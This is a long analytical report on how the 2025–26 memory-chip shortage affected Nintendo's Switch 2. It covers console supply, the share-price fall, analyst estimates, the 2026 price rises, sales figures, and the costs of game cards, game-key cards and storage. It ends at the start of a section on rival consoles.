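Supply then improved even as memory became scarcer. In July 2025, Furukawa said that some Japanese retailers were starting to sell the console in their shops without a lottery. By November the console was easier to buy overseas, but customers in Japan still could not rely on finding one in stock. In an interview that the newspaper Kyoto Shimbun published on 9 January 2026, Furukawa said that supply was stabilising worldwide and "Japan is the only one that is a little behind". He expected the extra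 production for the holidays to help gradually.

Every Switch 2 contains the same amount of memory, so a memory shortage alone would not leave only one country short of consoles. Nintendo could have sent fewer consoles to Japan, where it charges less for them, but it sold more there than it had planned. Automaton reports 4.78 million consoles sold in Japan since launch, more than a quarter of the worldwide total. These figures suggest that strong demand caused the Japanese shortage.

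Furukawa discussed memory in the same interview, again as a matter of cost. According to VGC's *Nintendo is monitoring high RAM prices and tariff impacts very closely*, he called the memory market "very volatile" but saw no immediate impact on earnings. He said Nintendo bought parts according to its medium- and long-term business plans and had to watch the market closely. He declined to discuss a possible price increase because the question was hypothetical.

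### Why Nintendo's shares fell 11%

Nintendo's shares fell 11% on 4 February, the day after the briefing, their steepest drop in 18 months according to Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026). Scientific American mentioned the fall right after describing Furukawa's warning about memory, but investors had several other reasons to sell.

One reason Nintendo's shares fell was that its forecasts disappointed investors. The company still expected an annual net profit of ¥350 billion, while analysts expected ¥406 billion on average (Nussey, 2026, *Nintendo shares slide 11% as Switch 2 momentum fears grow*, Reuters).

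Reports disagree on whether Nintendo's profit for the quarter beat expectations. Bloomberg's *Nintendo's Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) reported that profit rose by 23%, less than expected. GMT Eight's *Nintendo Stock Plummets Amid Memory Chip Shortage and Revenue Miss* (2026), summarising a CNBC report, said that profit rose by 24%, beating forecasts, but that revenue fell short. The two reports may have used different measures of profit.

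Nintendo was also keeping a smaller share of its revenue as profit. Sales in April to December 2025 nearly doubled from a year earlier, to ¥1,905.8 billion, but operating profit rose only 21.3%, to ¥300.3 billion, according to Nintendo's *2026年3月期第3四半期 決算説明資料* (2026). The operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) fell from 25.9% to 15.8%. At the earlier margin, the same sales would have produced about ¥494 billion in operating profit.

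Memory prices probably explain little of this drop, since Furukawa said they had not significantly affected hardware profit. A new console brings in a lot of revenue and little profit, so a launch year tends to lower the margin. American tariffs also reduced profit. Nintendo had projected at the start of the fiscal year that they would cost several tens of billions of yen, and Furukawa said in January that first-half costs had matched that projection.

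Furukawa confirmed that the higher share of sales in Japan was also lowering profit, and that overseas sales had been somewhat weaker than expected. Nintendo sold the cheaper Japanese-language model for ¥49,980 and paid for most parts in dollars. A console that costs $400 to make, for example, costs ¥60,000 when a dollar buys ¥150 and ¥64,000 at ¥160. Because the Japanese price stays the same, a weaker yen increases the loss on each console.

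Some investors doubted that the Switch 2 had enough major games to keep selling. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors noted that it was selling less software than its predecessor had, and expected competition from *Grand Theft Auto VI* later in the year.

Fears about memory had already lowered the share price. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware attributed a one-day 4.7% fall to concern about component costs, and the shares went on to have their worst month since 2008. The Star reported just before the results that investors had halved their bets against Nintendo's shares since August, a sign that few expected bad news. The weak results therefore probably surprised investors more than the memory warning did, although no one can measure how much each contributed to the fall.

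UBS raised its rating on Nintendo's shares from "sell" to "neutral" on 4 February but lowered its target price from ¥10,400 to ¥9,900, according to the bank's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*. The shares stood at ¥8,973.

### What analysts expected for the Switch 2

Analysts disagreed about how badly the memory shortage would hurt the Switch 2, but the best-known estimates were all about cost. UBS expected memory to add $74 to the cost of each console, close to Naidu's 15% price increase of about $68.

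Yasuda's estimate of a ¥25,000 loss on each Japanese-language console is based on a production cost of around $400. Semiconductors, including memory and Nvidia's graphics processor, make up about $300 of that, and the battery and casing add more than $80. Yasuda assumed that Nintendo received about ¥41,000 from retailers for each console. Memory accounts for only part of the loss, since Nintendo had set a low price for Japan before memory prices surged.

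Analysts disagreed about how long Nintendo's inventories and contracts would protect it. Atul Goyal of the investment bank Jefferies expected "sizable inventories and long-term contracts" to shield it for several quarters, according to Reuters' *Nintendo posts quarterly profit rise, sees no major hit from chip price spike*. Yasuda thought agreements with suppliers such as SK Hynix would protect the company in the next fiscal year, but Kazunori Ito of Morningstar expected consoles to become even less profitable as soon as that year began, Nussey reported.

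Minami Munakata of Goldman Sachs called concerns that the Switch 2 would become unprofitable "overdone", and pointed to Nintendo's policy of not selling hardware at a loss. That policy is weaker evidence than it seems, because Furukawa said Nintendo tried to follow it as far as possible. Nintendo could also avoid selling at a loss by raising the console's price.

Smithers was the most pessimistic, calling the cost of building the console "an absolute horror show", but told Bloomberg that Nintendo was "selling tons of consoles" and that sales were not the problem.

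The price forecasts behind such estimates soon looked too low. In January, Citigroup analysts expected average selling prices to rise in 2026 by 120% for DRAM and 90% for NAND flash, but DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. If Nintendo's contracts followed the market, its costs would rise by more than these analysts had allowed for.

### Could Nintendo have understated the risk?

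Nintendo had reasons to sound confident. McKay had predicted before the briefing that comments on memory could briefly raise investors' confidence. Admitting to a shortage might also have weakened Nintendo's position in price talks with chipmakers and encouraged resellers to hoard consoles. It might have led game developers to reconsider their plans, since they choose platforms partly by how many players they expect to reach.

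But Furukawa also gave investors bad news, warning them about profit in the same sentence in which he reassured them about supply. Nintendo had admitted to a parts shortage before, when it lowered its forecast for the original Switch in November 2022. It also publishes sales figures every quarter, so it could not have hidden a serious shortfall for long.

A better reason for caution is that Furukawa's assurance was about Nintendo's production plans, and on 3 February the company had not yet published a sales forecast for the next fiscal year. A manufacturer can meet its plan if it has already cut the plan to match the memory it can get. In May, Nintendo forecast sales of 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles for the year to March 2027, after selling 19.86 million by the end of March 2026, according to GamesBeat. The lower number alone does not show whether Nintendo expected less demand or less memory.

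A production cut that Nintendo blamed on a lack of memory would have shown the assurance to be wrong. So would consoles selling out in many countries at once without a surge in demand, or a supplier failing to deliver memory that Nintendo had ordered and forcing it to leave production lines idle. A higher console price or a lower profit would not have shown this, because either can happen when consoles are plentiful.

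Nintendo was still saying in November 2026 that it could secure enough memory, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase and has enough quantities for memory* (2026). By then, however, Furukawa was saying that shortages and higher prices could affect the company in the year from April 2027, as Telepolis' Polish report *Prezes Nintendo mówi o podwyżkach cen Switcha 2 i problemach z RAM-em* noted.

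## What happened to Switch 2 prices, supply and sales after February?

Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 in Japan in May 2026 and in North America and Europe in September. From April to September it sold 37% fewer consoles than in the same months of 2025, though it kept telling investors it could get the memory it needed. Sales probably fell mostly because the launch year had been exceptionally strong, and in Japan also because of the price rise and early buying.

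### The price rises

In February, Furukawa had said that Nintendo had made no decision to change the console's price. On 8 May the company announced increases in four markets. The games site Gematsu published the details:

| Market | Old price | New price | Increase | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Japanese-language model) | ¥49,980 | ¥59,980 | 20% | 25 May 2026 |
| United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | 1 September 2026 |
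| Canada | C$629.99 | C$679.99 | 8% | 1 September 2026 |
| Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% | 1 September 2026 |

The American prices exclude tax. The European ones include it, and are the prices in Nintendo's own online store.

Nintendo's May price increase in Japan applied only to the Japanese-language Switch 2, on which Yasuda had estimated a loss of about ¥25,000 per console. Even if shops had passed the whole ¥10,000 increase on to Nintendo, it would have covered only two-fifths of that loss. Nintendo did not change the price of the multi-language model, which it sells only through its online store and launched at ¥69,980, far above the price of the Japanese-language version.

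Customers had 17 days to buy at the old price in Japan and almost four months in the other markets. This difference matters when interpreting the sales figures.

The new American price of $499.99 was lower than the about $518 that Naidu's January estimate implied, and just under the $500 that McKay had warned against exceeding.

### Why Nintendo raised its prices

In the announcement, Nintendo gave little explanation beyond "changes in market conditions", which it expected to last. At the May results briefing, Furukawa told investors that no single factor was responsible and cited the prices of memory and other components, exchange rates and the price of oil, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M*.

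Nintendo expected the cost pressure to continue over the medium to long term and thought hardware profitability would "suffer significantly" at the old prices, so it passed part of its costs on to buyers. If the cost increase had looked temporary, Furukawa said, the company could have held its prices, worked on making production more efficient and continued to build the installed base.

Furukawa said the increases differed because market changes had affected each region to a different degree. At the exchange rates Nintendo assumed for the year (¥150 to the dollar and ¥175 to the euro), the American increase equaled ¥7,500 and the European increase ¥5,250, compared with ¥10,000 in Japan. Japan still had the cheapest Switch 2 by a wide margin, with a new price equivalent to about $400.

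Nintendo also raised the prices of its older consoles in Japan, which supports Furukawa's point that memory was not the only cause:

| Console in Japan | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (OLED model) | ¥37,980 | ¥47,980 | 26% |
| Switch | ¥32,978 | ¥43,980 | 33% |
| Switch Lite | ¥21,978 | ¥29,980 | 36% |

The original Switch has a third as much memory as the Switch 2, yet its price rose by slightly more in yen. The weak yen is a likelier explanation than memory costs for much of that increase. Nintendo also raised the price of a year's individual subscription to its online service in Japan from ¥2,400 to ¥3,000. It said it wanted to bring prices in different regions into line, which is unrelated to the cost of consoles.

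### The ¥100 billion forecast

In its May results, Nintendo (2026) allowed about ¥100 billion for more expensive components, "particularly for memory", and American tariffs in its cost forecast for the year to March 2027. It expected ordinary profit (profit before tax and one-off items) to fall by ¥112.1 billion to ¥430 billion.

Nintendo planned to sell 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles in the year, so the ¥100 billion works out to about ¥6,060 per console, or roughly $40 at ¥150 to the dollar.

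Memory should account for less than that, because the ¥100 billion also covers tariffs and other components. Furukawa declined to explain the calculation in detail, saying only that Nintendo had estimated the effect of component prices from its sales plans and purchasing, then added the effect of tariffs. If tariffs made up ¥30 billion, for instance, ¥70 billion would remain for components, or about ¥4,240 ($28) per console. Some of that might be for the original Switch or game cartridges, which would lower the Switch 2's share further.

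The $40 is only a rough ceiling. Nintendo made the forecast in May, so it could have paid more if memory prices then rose faster than it expected. The figure is also an average for the whole year, and a console built from old stock costs less than one built from newly bought parts. For example, if the 6.49 million consoles sold from April to September each cost an extra ¥3,000, the remaining 10 million would each have to cost about ¥8,000 ($54) extra for the total to reach ¥100 billion.

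This difference between early and late consoles may help explain why Nintendo's forecast looks low next to the UBS analyst's estimate that memory would add $74 to the cost of each Switch 2. At $74 each, 16.5 million consoles would add about ¥183 billion, nearly twice Nintendo's total for components and tariffs together. But the analyst was estimating how high the cost would climb before the end of 2026, and many of the consoles sold earlier in the fiscal year probably contained cheaper memory.

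The ¥100 billion does not include an estimate of lost sales. Nintendo accounted for the new prices separately in its forecast. Furukawa acknowledged that the new prices raised the "barrier for entry" for potential buyers, but would not say how many sales he expected to lose.

### Sales from launch to September 2026

Nintendo sold 19.86 million Switch 2 consoles in the year to March 2026, beating its original forecast of 15 million and its revised forecast of 19 million. In February it appeared to expect sales of only 1.63 million for January to March, but it sold 2.49 million, helped by *Pokémon Pokopia*, a Switch 2 game released in March.

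Jiji Press' *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* reported that the company forecast sales of 16.5 million for the following year, a fall of 16.9%. Furukawa said the forecast reflected current sales and how earlier Nintendo consoles had sold in their second year. Nintendo also noted that an unusually large share of sales had come in the launch year, and partly blamed the price rise for the expected fall, according to Perfectly Nintendo's *Nintendo Financials (May 2026)* (2026). These reasons all concern demand, which makes it less likely that Nintendo had quietly cut its plan to fit the memory it could get, though memory supply may still have played a part.

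If Nintendo met the lower forecast, the Switch 2 would still have sold about 36.4 million units in its first 22 months, more than the original Switch sold in the same period after its launch.

These are Nintendo's figures for consoles shipped to shops (sell-in):

| Quarter | Switch 2 consoles sold | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 (on sale from 5 June) | 5.82 million | – |
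| Jul–Sep 2025 | 4.54 million | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 7.01 million | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 2.49 million | – |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 3.82 million | down 34% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 2.67 million | down 41% |

Theriault (2026) reported in *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* that Nintendo had sold a total of 26.35 million Switch 2 consoles by the end of September 2026. The company kept its forecast for the year at 16.5 million.

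To meet that forecast, Nintendo needs to sell just over 10 million consoles from October 2026 to March 2027. That is about 5% more than the 9.5 million it sold in the same six months a year earlier, when prices were lower. In the two quarters before October 2026, sales fell by more than a third. If Nintendo sells 2.49 million consoles from January to March, as it did in 2026, it has to sell about 7.5 million from October to December, half a million more than in the console's first holiday season.

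### Higher profit from fewer consoles

Nintendo's operating profit for April to September rose 49.1% to ¥216.5 billion, even though revenue fell 12.1% to ¥966 billion (Rob, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 hits 26.35M units as Q2 operating profit jumps 49%*). Game*Spark's report on the results, *スイッチ2は2,635万台。任天堂、ゲーム機本体の販売減も営業利益は大幅増* (2026), attributes the increase to tariff refunds and games making up a larger share of Nintendo's sales. Games are the more profitable part of the business.

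The refund of American tariffs was about $300 million, or ¥45 billion at Nintendo's assumed exchange rate. That is almost half the ¥100 billion in extra costs the company had forecast. Without the refund, operating profit would have been roughly ¥171 billion, still about 18% higher than the ¥145.1 billion of a year earlier. The refund raised profit in a year when memory was expensive, but it did not lower the cost of future consoles.

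All of the growth in profit came in the first of the two quarters. Operating profit for April to June rose to ¥142.5 billion from ¥56.9 billion a year earlier, according to Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026), published in August. For July to September it fell by 16% to ¥73.9 billion, less than analysts had expected. Revenue for that quarter was ¥448.2 billion, also below the average forecast of ¥481.4 billion, according to RYT9's *นินเทนโด เผยยอดขาย Switch 2 ไตรมาส 2 ร่วง 41%* (2026).

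The weaker quarter shows little sign of damage from memory costs. Operating profit was 16.5% of revenue, compared with 16.7% a year earlier, so profit fell mainly because Nintendo sold less. Download sales rose by 36%, which probably helped offset some of the increase in hardware costs.

Nintendo left its net profit forecast for the year at ¥310 billion. It had already earned about ¥221 billion, so the forecast implies only about ¥89 billion for the half that includes the holidays. Nintendo may simply have been cautious, but Furukawa had also warned investors that memory would cost more in that half.

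### What Nintendo said in November

On 5 November, Furukawa said in answer to separate questions that Nintendo was not considering another price rise and was well placed to secure the memory it needed. GamesRadar+ reported the remarks in *No more Switch 2 price hikes yet, Nintendo president says*, citing Reuters.

Within days, outlets ran headlines saying that Nintendo could not rule out an increase, which doesn't contradict the earlier reports. In the investor Q&A, Furukawa said that Nintendo would respond to a moderate rise in costs by making production more efficient and absorbing what it could of the rest. If it could not absorb the costs over the medium to long term and still keep its business healthy, he said, "we will need to consider price revisions" (quoted in GamesRadar+, *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*). Lilly (2026), in *No, Nintendo Did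 Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes*, also distinguished between having no current plan to raise prices and ruling out a later increase.

This is the test Nintendo applied in May, when it decided that high costs would last too long to absorb. Furukawa also said at the time that component prices might affect the company in the following fiscal year. A further price rise in 2027 would therefore be consistent with his November statements.

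Laameche (2026) gives the fullest account of the Q&A, in Japanese, in *任天堂、部材価格高騰で価格改定の可能性に言及*. Furukawa told investors that higher material costs were gradually appearing in Nintendo's accounts, and that the effect would be larger from October than in the previous six months. By then, more of the parts in the consoles it sold would have been bought at the higher prices. Analysts had predicted in January that the effect would be delayed.

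Nintendo's inventories grew 51%, from ¥539.8 billion at the end of March to ¥814.5 billion at the end of September. Furukawa said this was because the company was holding more finished products for the holidays, paying more for memory and other materials, and buying materials under a plan meant to keep production stable. He also cited the Switch 2's cost per unit, which is higher than that of Nintendo's earlier consoles.

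The inventory figure is in yen, so it rises when chips get more expensive and can't show how many extra consoles or chips Nintendo had. Still, Furukawa named finished products first among the causes of the increase, which doesn't suggest that Nintendo was struggling to build enough consoles.

His assurance about supply was also easier to check than his February one, because Nintendo had since published a sales forecast for the year. By November, Nintendo had reported results twice without lowering that forecast.

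At the start of the holiday season, a remake of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* sold 5.2 million copies in four days, according to a headline published on 11 November alongside *Nintendo eager to avoid Switch 2 price hike* (Kerr, 2026). *Pokopia* had taken about seven months to reach 5.3 million. Many buyers of the remake already owned a Switch 2, so these sales do not show how many consoles Nintendo was selling. Furukawa said the next few weeks would be very important for meeting the console forecast.

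### Why did sales fall?

In its headline, RYT9 blamed the 41% fall in July to September on higher console prices and rising chip costs. That is probably not the full explanation, because the new prices in the United States, Canada and Europe applied only from 1 September. In July and August, buyers in most of the world still paid the old price.

Only Japan had the higher price for the whole quarter, and its market is too small to account for the worldwide fall. Nintendo sold 1.87 million fewer consoles in the quarter than in July to September 2025. Japan accounted for about 28% of all Switch 2 sales up to the end of December 2025. If its share was the same in July to September 2025, Nintendo sold around 1.25 million consoles there. If sales in Japan had then halved, that would explain only a third of the worldwide fall. Even if they had stopped completely, sales in other countries would have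 had to fall by at least 600,000.

Nintendo sold 5.82 million Switch 2 consoles in 26 days in June 2025, or about 224,000 a day, compared with about 42,000 a day in April to June 2026. No console keeps up its launch pace, because the keenest buyers buy first. The launch rush continued in July to September 2025, when shops in Japan were only starting to sell the console without lotteries.

Nintendo sold 2.67 million Switch 2 consoles in July to September 2026, slightly more than in January to March, before it had raised any prices. Sales in January to March were low because Nintendo had shipped extra consoles to shops before the holidays, but the comparison still suggests that sales had settled to a lower level before the price rise. GamesRadar+ notes that the Switch 2 was still ahead of the original Switch and the PS5.

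Furukawa said that people in Japan had rushed to buy the console before the price rise on 25 May, and that sales to players had then calmed down. He also said the console had already spread faster in Japan than any earlier Nintendo machine, which left fewer eager buyers. The rush brought some sales forward from the July–September quarter to the April–June quarter, which helps explain why worldwide sales fell from 3.82 million to 2.67 million.

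The same explanation doesn't work for the other regions. Customers there could buy at the old price until the end of August, so any rush should have raised sales in July and August. Sales would then fall in the holiday quarter, when Nintendo needs them to be highest. Furukawa said in November that sales outside Japan had changed less around the price rise than sales in Japan. Between the announcement and the increase, Nintendo had offered bundles of the console with games.

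Those bundles also make the effect of the higher price hard to measure. GamesRadar+ reports that Nintendo changed its bundles after the increase and kept the average price of a Switch 2 fairly steady. That average can stay level while the console itself costs more, for example if fewer people buy it in an expensive bundle. A small change in one month's sales also doesn't show how families will respond to a $500 console at Christmas. Higher prices may yet do more harm overseas than the figures to September suggest.

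A shortage of major games probably contributed too. Furukawa told investors in May that big releases had historically increased console sales, and *Pokopia* had just done so. Nintendo's best-selling new game from July to September was *Rhythm Heaven Groove*, with 2.89 million copies. *Tomodachi Life: Living the Dream* had sold 8.81 million copies since the spring. Both games run on the original Switch, so neither gave its owners a reason to replace it. *Splatoon Raiders* and *Fire Emblem: Fortune's Weave*, which do require a Switch 2, sold 2.42 million and 1.31 million copies, although *Fortune's Weave* had been out for only two weeks.

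Of the possible effects, a console shortage has the least evidence. Nintendo promoted the Switch 2 with bundles during the summer, which it would have had little reason to do if it could not meet demand. It also built up finished stock and kept its sales forecast. In November, Furukawa was concerned about whether enough people would buy the console.

Sales from October to December should help separate these explanations, since *Ocarina of Time* gives players a reason to buy a Switch 2 and the higher price applies in all four markets. If Nintendo sells about 7.5 million consoles, the price will have mattered less than the shortage of games. If sales fall well short of that and shops have plenty of stock, the price is the more likely cause.

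## How does the shortage affect game cartridges and storage cards?

The shortage has made it more expensive to sell Switch 2 games on cartridges and to store downloaded games. Switch 2 cartridges, which Nintendo calls game cards, contain NAND flash, as do the storage cards players buy when the console fills up. A publisher can avoid the cost of that flash by selling a game-key card, a cartridge that unlocks a download instead of holding the game, but the player then needs space to store the download.

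### Why game cards cost more than discs

A Nintendo game card needs enough flash memory to hold the game, so the publisher of a large game pays for a lot of memory in every copy. Publishers don't have to buy any flash for downloads or for PlayStation and Xbox discs, which contain no memory chips.

Switch 2 game cards use 3D TLC NAND flash, according to the blog Nintendo Patents Watch, cited in TechSpot's *NAND shortages are making Switch 2 game cards up to twice as costly*. The spot price of 512 gigabits (64 gigabytes) of TLC flash rose from $2.85 in September 2025 to $20.08 a year later. That is roughly the price of the flash in a 64-gigabyte card, though Nintendo probably pays less because contract prices rose more slowly.

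In November 2026, Furukawa told investors that higher component prices were affecting game cards too, though less than consoles (Reynolds, 2026, *Report Indicates That Physical Switch 2 Games Are Very Expensive To Produce*). He did not give an amount.

Supply could also become a problem. Macronix, which makes memory chips for Nintendo's cards, is winding down that business to pursue more profitable sales to AI data centres. TechSpot expects the effect to be limited, because the Japanese chipmaker Rohm and its subsidiary Lapis still supply Nintendo.

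### How game-key cards work

When a player first inserts a game-key card, the console downloads the whole game, which takes up as much storage as a digital purchase. After that the player can play offline, but only with the card in the console, according to a Nintendo statement quoted by Iggy of the fan site NintendoSoup. But the owner can lend or resell the card, and the publisher can sell a boxed copy in shops.

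Game-key cards are not usually cheaper for buyers. In *The Cost of Ownership*, the price tracker Deku Deals compared North American list prices and found a median of $59.99 for both formats.

### What publishers reportedly pay

In early December 2026, Stephen Totilo of the newsletter Game File published figures from unnamed sources on what publishers pay to release a physical game. Nintendo has not confirmed them.

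| Format | Reported cost per copy |
|---|---|
| Switch 2 game card, 64 GB | $17–20 |
| Switch 2 game-key card, download of 25–100 GB | about $10, plus manufacturing |
| PlayStation or Xbox disc | about $9 |

According to Tony (2026) in *Game Key Cards bleiben Thema*, *Nintendo Once Again Lets Down Fans Of Physical Media* (Walker, 2026) put the full card at $23. Tony thought this estimate might come from different sources.

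TechSpot's "up to twice as costly" compares $20 with $10 but leaves out the cost of making the game-key card, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.

These amounts appear to include Nintendo's fee for letting a publisher sell on its console, although some articles describe them as production costs. The $10 charge for a game-key card depends on the size of the download, even though the card doesn't store the game. The price difference between the two Switch 2 formats, at most $10, is therefore a better estimate of what the flash memory adds to a publisher's costs than the full $17–20.

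Totilo's figures also don't show how much of the cost is due to the shortage, because they include no price from before it began. Haddick (2026), in *Why Even Nintendo Is Releasing Games On Game Key Cards*, thought cards had probably become more expensive to make since the console's launch, but said Nintendo might be absorbing the increase. If so, publishers would be paying about the same as before and Nintendo would be earning less per card.

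### A publisher's choice for a 50-gigabyte game

Take a 50-gigabyte game that sells for $60. It fits on a 64-gigabyte card, and as a game-key card it falls into the $10 band. Haddick worked through Totilo's figures for a game at this price:

| Per copy | Download | Game-key card | Full game card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's share | none | $18 | $18 |
| Paid to Nintendo | $18 | $10, plus manufacturing | $17–20 |
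| Left for the publisher | $42 | about $30 | $22–25 |

The publisher earns most per copy from a download, but a boxed edition may reach people who would not have bought the download, such as collectors and parents shopping for presents. A publisher that earns $3 million from 100,000 game-key cards would have earned the same from about 71,000 downloads, so the boxed edition pays off only if at least 29,000 of its buyers would not have bought the download. With a full card, that minimum rises to between 40,000 and 48,000 of the 100,000 buyers.

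Some players refuse to buy game-key cards, so a full card might sell better. To earn the same $3 million, the publisher would have to sell 120,000 to 136,000 full cards.

The full card is even riskier because the publisher pays $17–20 for each copy, whether or not it sells. The publisher may lose much less on an unsold game-key card, since Haddick describes the $10 as a charge per download.

The publisher could also charge more for the full card. Inin, which was releasing *R-Type Dimensions III*, calculated that a full card would add €15 to the price, according to Gizmodo's *The memory shortage could end the era of physical games*. Days later Inin lowered the figure to €10 because Nintendo had begun offering smaller cards. These hold 16 or 32 gigabytes and could save a publisher $5–10 per copy, according to *Switch 2 pub backs off Game Key Cards*, a December 2025 Ars Technica article, but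 they are too small for a 50-gigabyte game.

The largest games do not fit entirely on a 64-gigabyte card. *Final Fantasy VII Rebirth*, for example, takes up just over 100 gigabytes on the Switch 2.

On these figures, a publisher that expects few extra sales from shops should release its game only as a download. If it wants to sell in shops, the game-key card is the safer choice unless it has good reason to expect at least a fifth more sales from a full card.

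### The case of *Kirby and the World Beyond*

On 1 December 2026, Nintendo announced that the boxed edition of *Kirby and the World Beyond*, due on 4 March 2027, would cost $79.99 in the United States, and the download $69.99. The boxed edition is a game-key card, so its buyers pay $10 more and still have to download the game. They need at least 10 gigabytes of free storage (Reynolds, 2026, *Kirby And The World Beyond Will Be A Game-Key Card*).

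*Kirby and the World Beyond* is the first game-key card that Nintendo publishes itself in every region. *Pokopia* and *Hyrule Warriors: Age of Imprisonment* had other publishers in Japan, according to Theriault's *Kirby And The World Beyond Release Date, Pricing, And Format Announced* (2026). Nintendo had earlier said that the games it developed would come on full cards. Asked about the change, it said it chose "the most suitable format for each game based on its content", a statement also reported in GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo responds to Kirby game-key card backlash*.

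The cost of flash does not fully explain the decision. *Kirby* is a 9.7-gigabyte download, small enough for a 16-gigabyte card, while *Metroid Ravenous* is 20.2 gigabytes and comes on a full card. If Nintendo only wanted to save memory, it would more likely have chosen the larger game. TechSpot suggests that *Kirby*, which appears to have an open world, may need to load data faster than a card allows, while *Metroid*, a 2D game, is probably less demanding.

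The $10 difference in price is not a charge for flash memory either. Nintendo had already begun pricing downloads of its own games $10 below the physical editions in the United States, according to the blog post *More thoughts on Nintendo Switch 2 storage prices*, which describes the policy as new but doesn't date it. If a shop keeps 30% of the $79.99 price, Nintendo receives about $56 for a boxed copy, before manufacturing costs. It receives the full $69.99 for a download from its own store, so it would earn less from the boxed copy.

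### Why players need microSD Express cards

The Switch 2 has 256 gigabytes of built-in storage, and the system software uses some of it. *Final Fantasy XIV* alone takes up 117 gigabytes. Players who want to keep several large games installed can add a storage card, but it must be microSD Express. Cards bought for the original Switch do not work for Switch 2 games.

The Switch 2 requires microSD Express cards because many of its games would stutter on the ordinary microSD cards used in the original Switch. Those cards transfer at most about 100 megabytes per second. Express cards use the same kind of connection as the solid-state drives in PCs, which allows nearly ten times that speed.

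These are US prices for 1-terabyte Express cards:

| Date | Card | Price |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lexar | $200 |
| March 2026 | PNY | $199.99 |
| Around April 2026 | Lexar | $335 |
| 31 July 2026 | PNY | $371.99 |

The Lexar prices come from *More thoughts on Nintendo Switch 2 storage prices*, and the PNY prices from GamesRadar+'s *Just as I had feared, Switch 2 SD cards have not been spared*. The PNY card rose 86% in about four months, to more than four-fifths of the console's US price that July. Prices varied by brand. In late June, Nintendo Life's *Have You Bought A 1TB Micro SD Express Card Yet?* (2026) still listed 1TB cards from $200.

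At $371.99 per terabyte, a 50-gigabyte game takes up about $19 worth of space on a storage card, up from $10 at the old price. That $19 is more than the publisher saves by choosing a game-key card over a full one. Players can delete the game and reuse the space, so they don't spend $19 on storage for each purchase, but game-key cards still shift part of the cost of flash memory to them.

Expensive storage might also lead people to buy fewer games. Knight's *Surging NAND costs could hurt Nintendo Switch 2 software sales* reports a Bloomberg calculation that players had bought an average of 2.18 games per Switch 2 by the end of December 2025, compared with 3.88 per original Switch when that console had sold as many units. The shortage is unlikely to have caused this difference, although Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 users buying fewer games because of AI storage crisis* presented it as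 the cause. Storage cards had barely risen in price by then. The 512-gigabyte card that Tom's Hardware used as its example cost around $100 in late 2025 and $114.99 early the next year. Switch 2 owners can also play their old Switch games, so they have less need to buy new ones.

### Ownership, preservation and loading speed

Critics of game-key cards mainly object that the buyer does not own a working copy of the game. If Nintendo or the publisher stops offering the download, the card becomes useless to an owner who has deleted the game. For the same reason, libraries and museums cannot preserve a game by keeping its game-key card. A full card holds at least the version sold at release, although later fixes may require a download.

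Former Capcom developer Sugimori accepted part of this objection in a post reported in Automaton's *Nintendo's game key cards and pricing are not about greed*. Sugimori agreed that a publisher could make a game unplayable after someone had paid for it, but argued that physical goods also wear out. However, a publisher could do this after only a few years, when a cartridge would probably still work. Sugimori also made a business case for game-key cards, arguing that they make piracy harder and reduce the risk of unsold stock.

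For some games, publishers have a stronger argument than cost, which is that game cards are too slow. Players cannot copy a game from its card to the console's faster internal storage, Haddick notes, so the console has to keep reading from the card. Rob Bantin, an audio architect on *Star Wars Outlaws*, said that the game's engine relies heavily on loading data during play and that Switch 2 cards were too slow for it, according to Ars Technica's *Dev says Switch 2's physical Game Cards were too slow* (2025). This problem would remain even if flash were cheap. For games that would run well from a card, the publisher's argument is cost.

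### Did the shortage create game-key cards?

Nintendo introduced game-key cards in April 2025, months before memory prices surged. Nate Bihldorff, a senior executive at Nintendo of America, said at the time that some games were too big for a game card's memory, according to TechRadar's *Nintendo says its divisive Game-Key Cards will help 'future-proof' the Switch 2*. Furukawa also presented the cards as an option for larger games at that year's shareholder meeting, Notebookcheck's *Nintendo President Shuntaro Furukawa skirts Switch 2 game key card query* reported. TweakTown's *Gaming CEO explains why developers may not ship full games* notes that publishers had already saved money on the original Switch by using smaller cartridges.

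The shortage may explain why game-key cards have spread since then. Ryan Brown of Lost in Cult, a small publisher that releases its Switch 2 games on full cards, said in December 2026 that Nintendo was increasingly pushing publishers towards game-key cards. Nintendo would have a motive if its charge for a full card had not kept up with the price of flash. At the September spot price, the flash for a 64-gigabyte card would use up the entire $17–20. But Brown represents only one publisher, and attributed the push instead to Nintendo earning more when players buy digitally.

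Nintendo could earn even more by giving up physical games. It receives $18 from a $60 download and about $10 from a game-key card. According to My Nintendo News' *Stephen Totillo* (2026), Totilo thinks Nintendo probably accepts the lower income in exchange for "a dominating presence in retail". In October 2026 a Nintendo executive reaffirmed the company's commitment to physical games.

Nintendo has also made full cards cheaper during the shortage. Before it offered smaller sizes, a publisher had to pay for 64 gigabytes even if its game needed only 10, according to Parreno (2026) in *Rumor*. *MIO: Memories in Orbit* has since come out on a full card for $30, half the usual price of a boxed Switch 2 game.

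## How did the shortage affect PlayStation 5, Xbox and Valve's devices?

Sony, Microsoft and Valve all raised their US prices in 2026 by more than Nintendo did. Microsoft and Valve also said they could not make enough machines to meet demand. Sony said in February that it had secured enough memory to last through 2026, and its games business later earned more while selling fewer consoles.

Valve runs Steam, a large online store for PC games. It makes two devices that compete with consoles: the Steam Deck, a handheld PC, and the Steam Machine, a small desktop PC that it launched in June 2026.

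### How much did prices rise?

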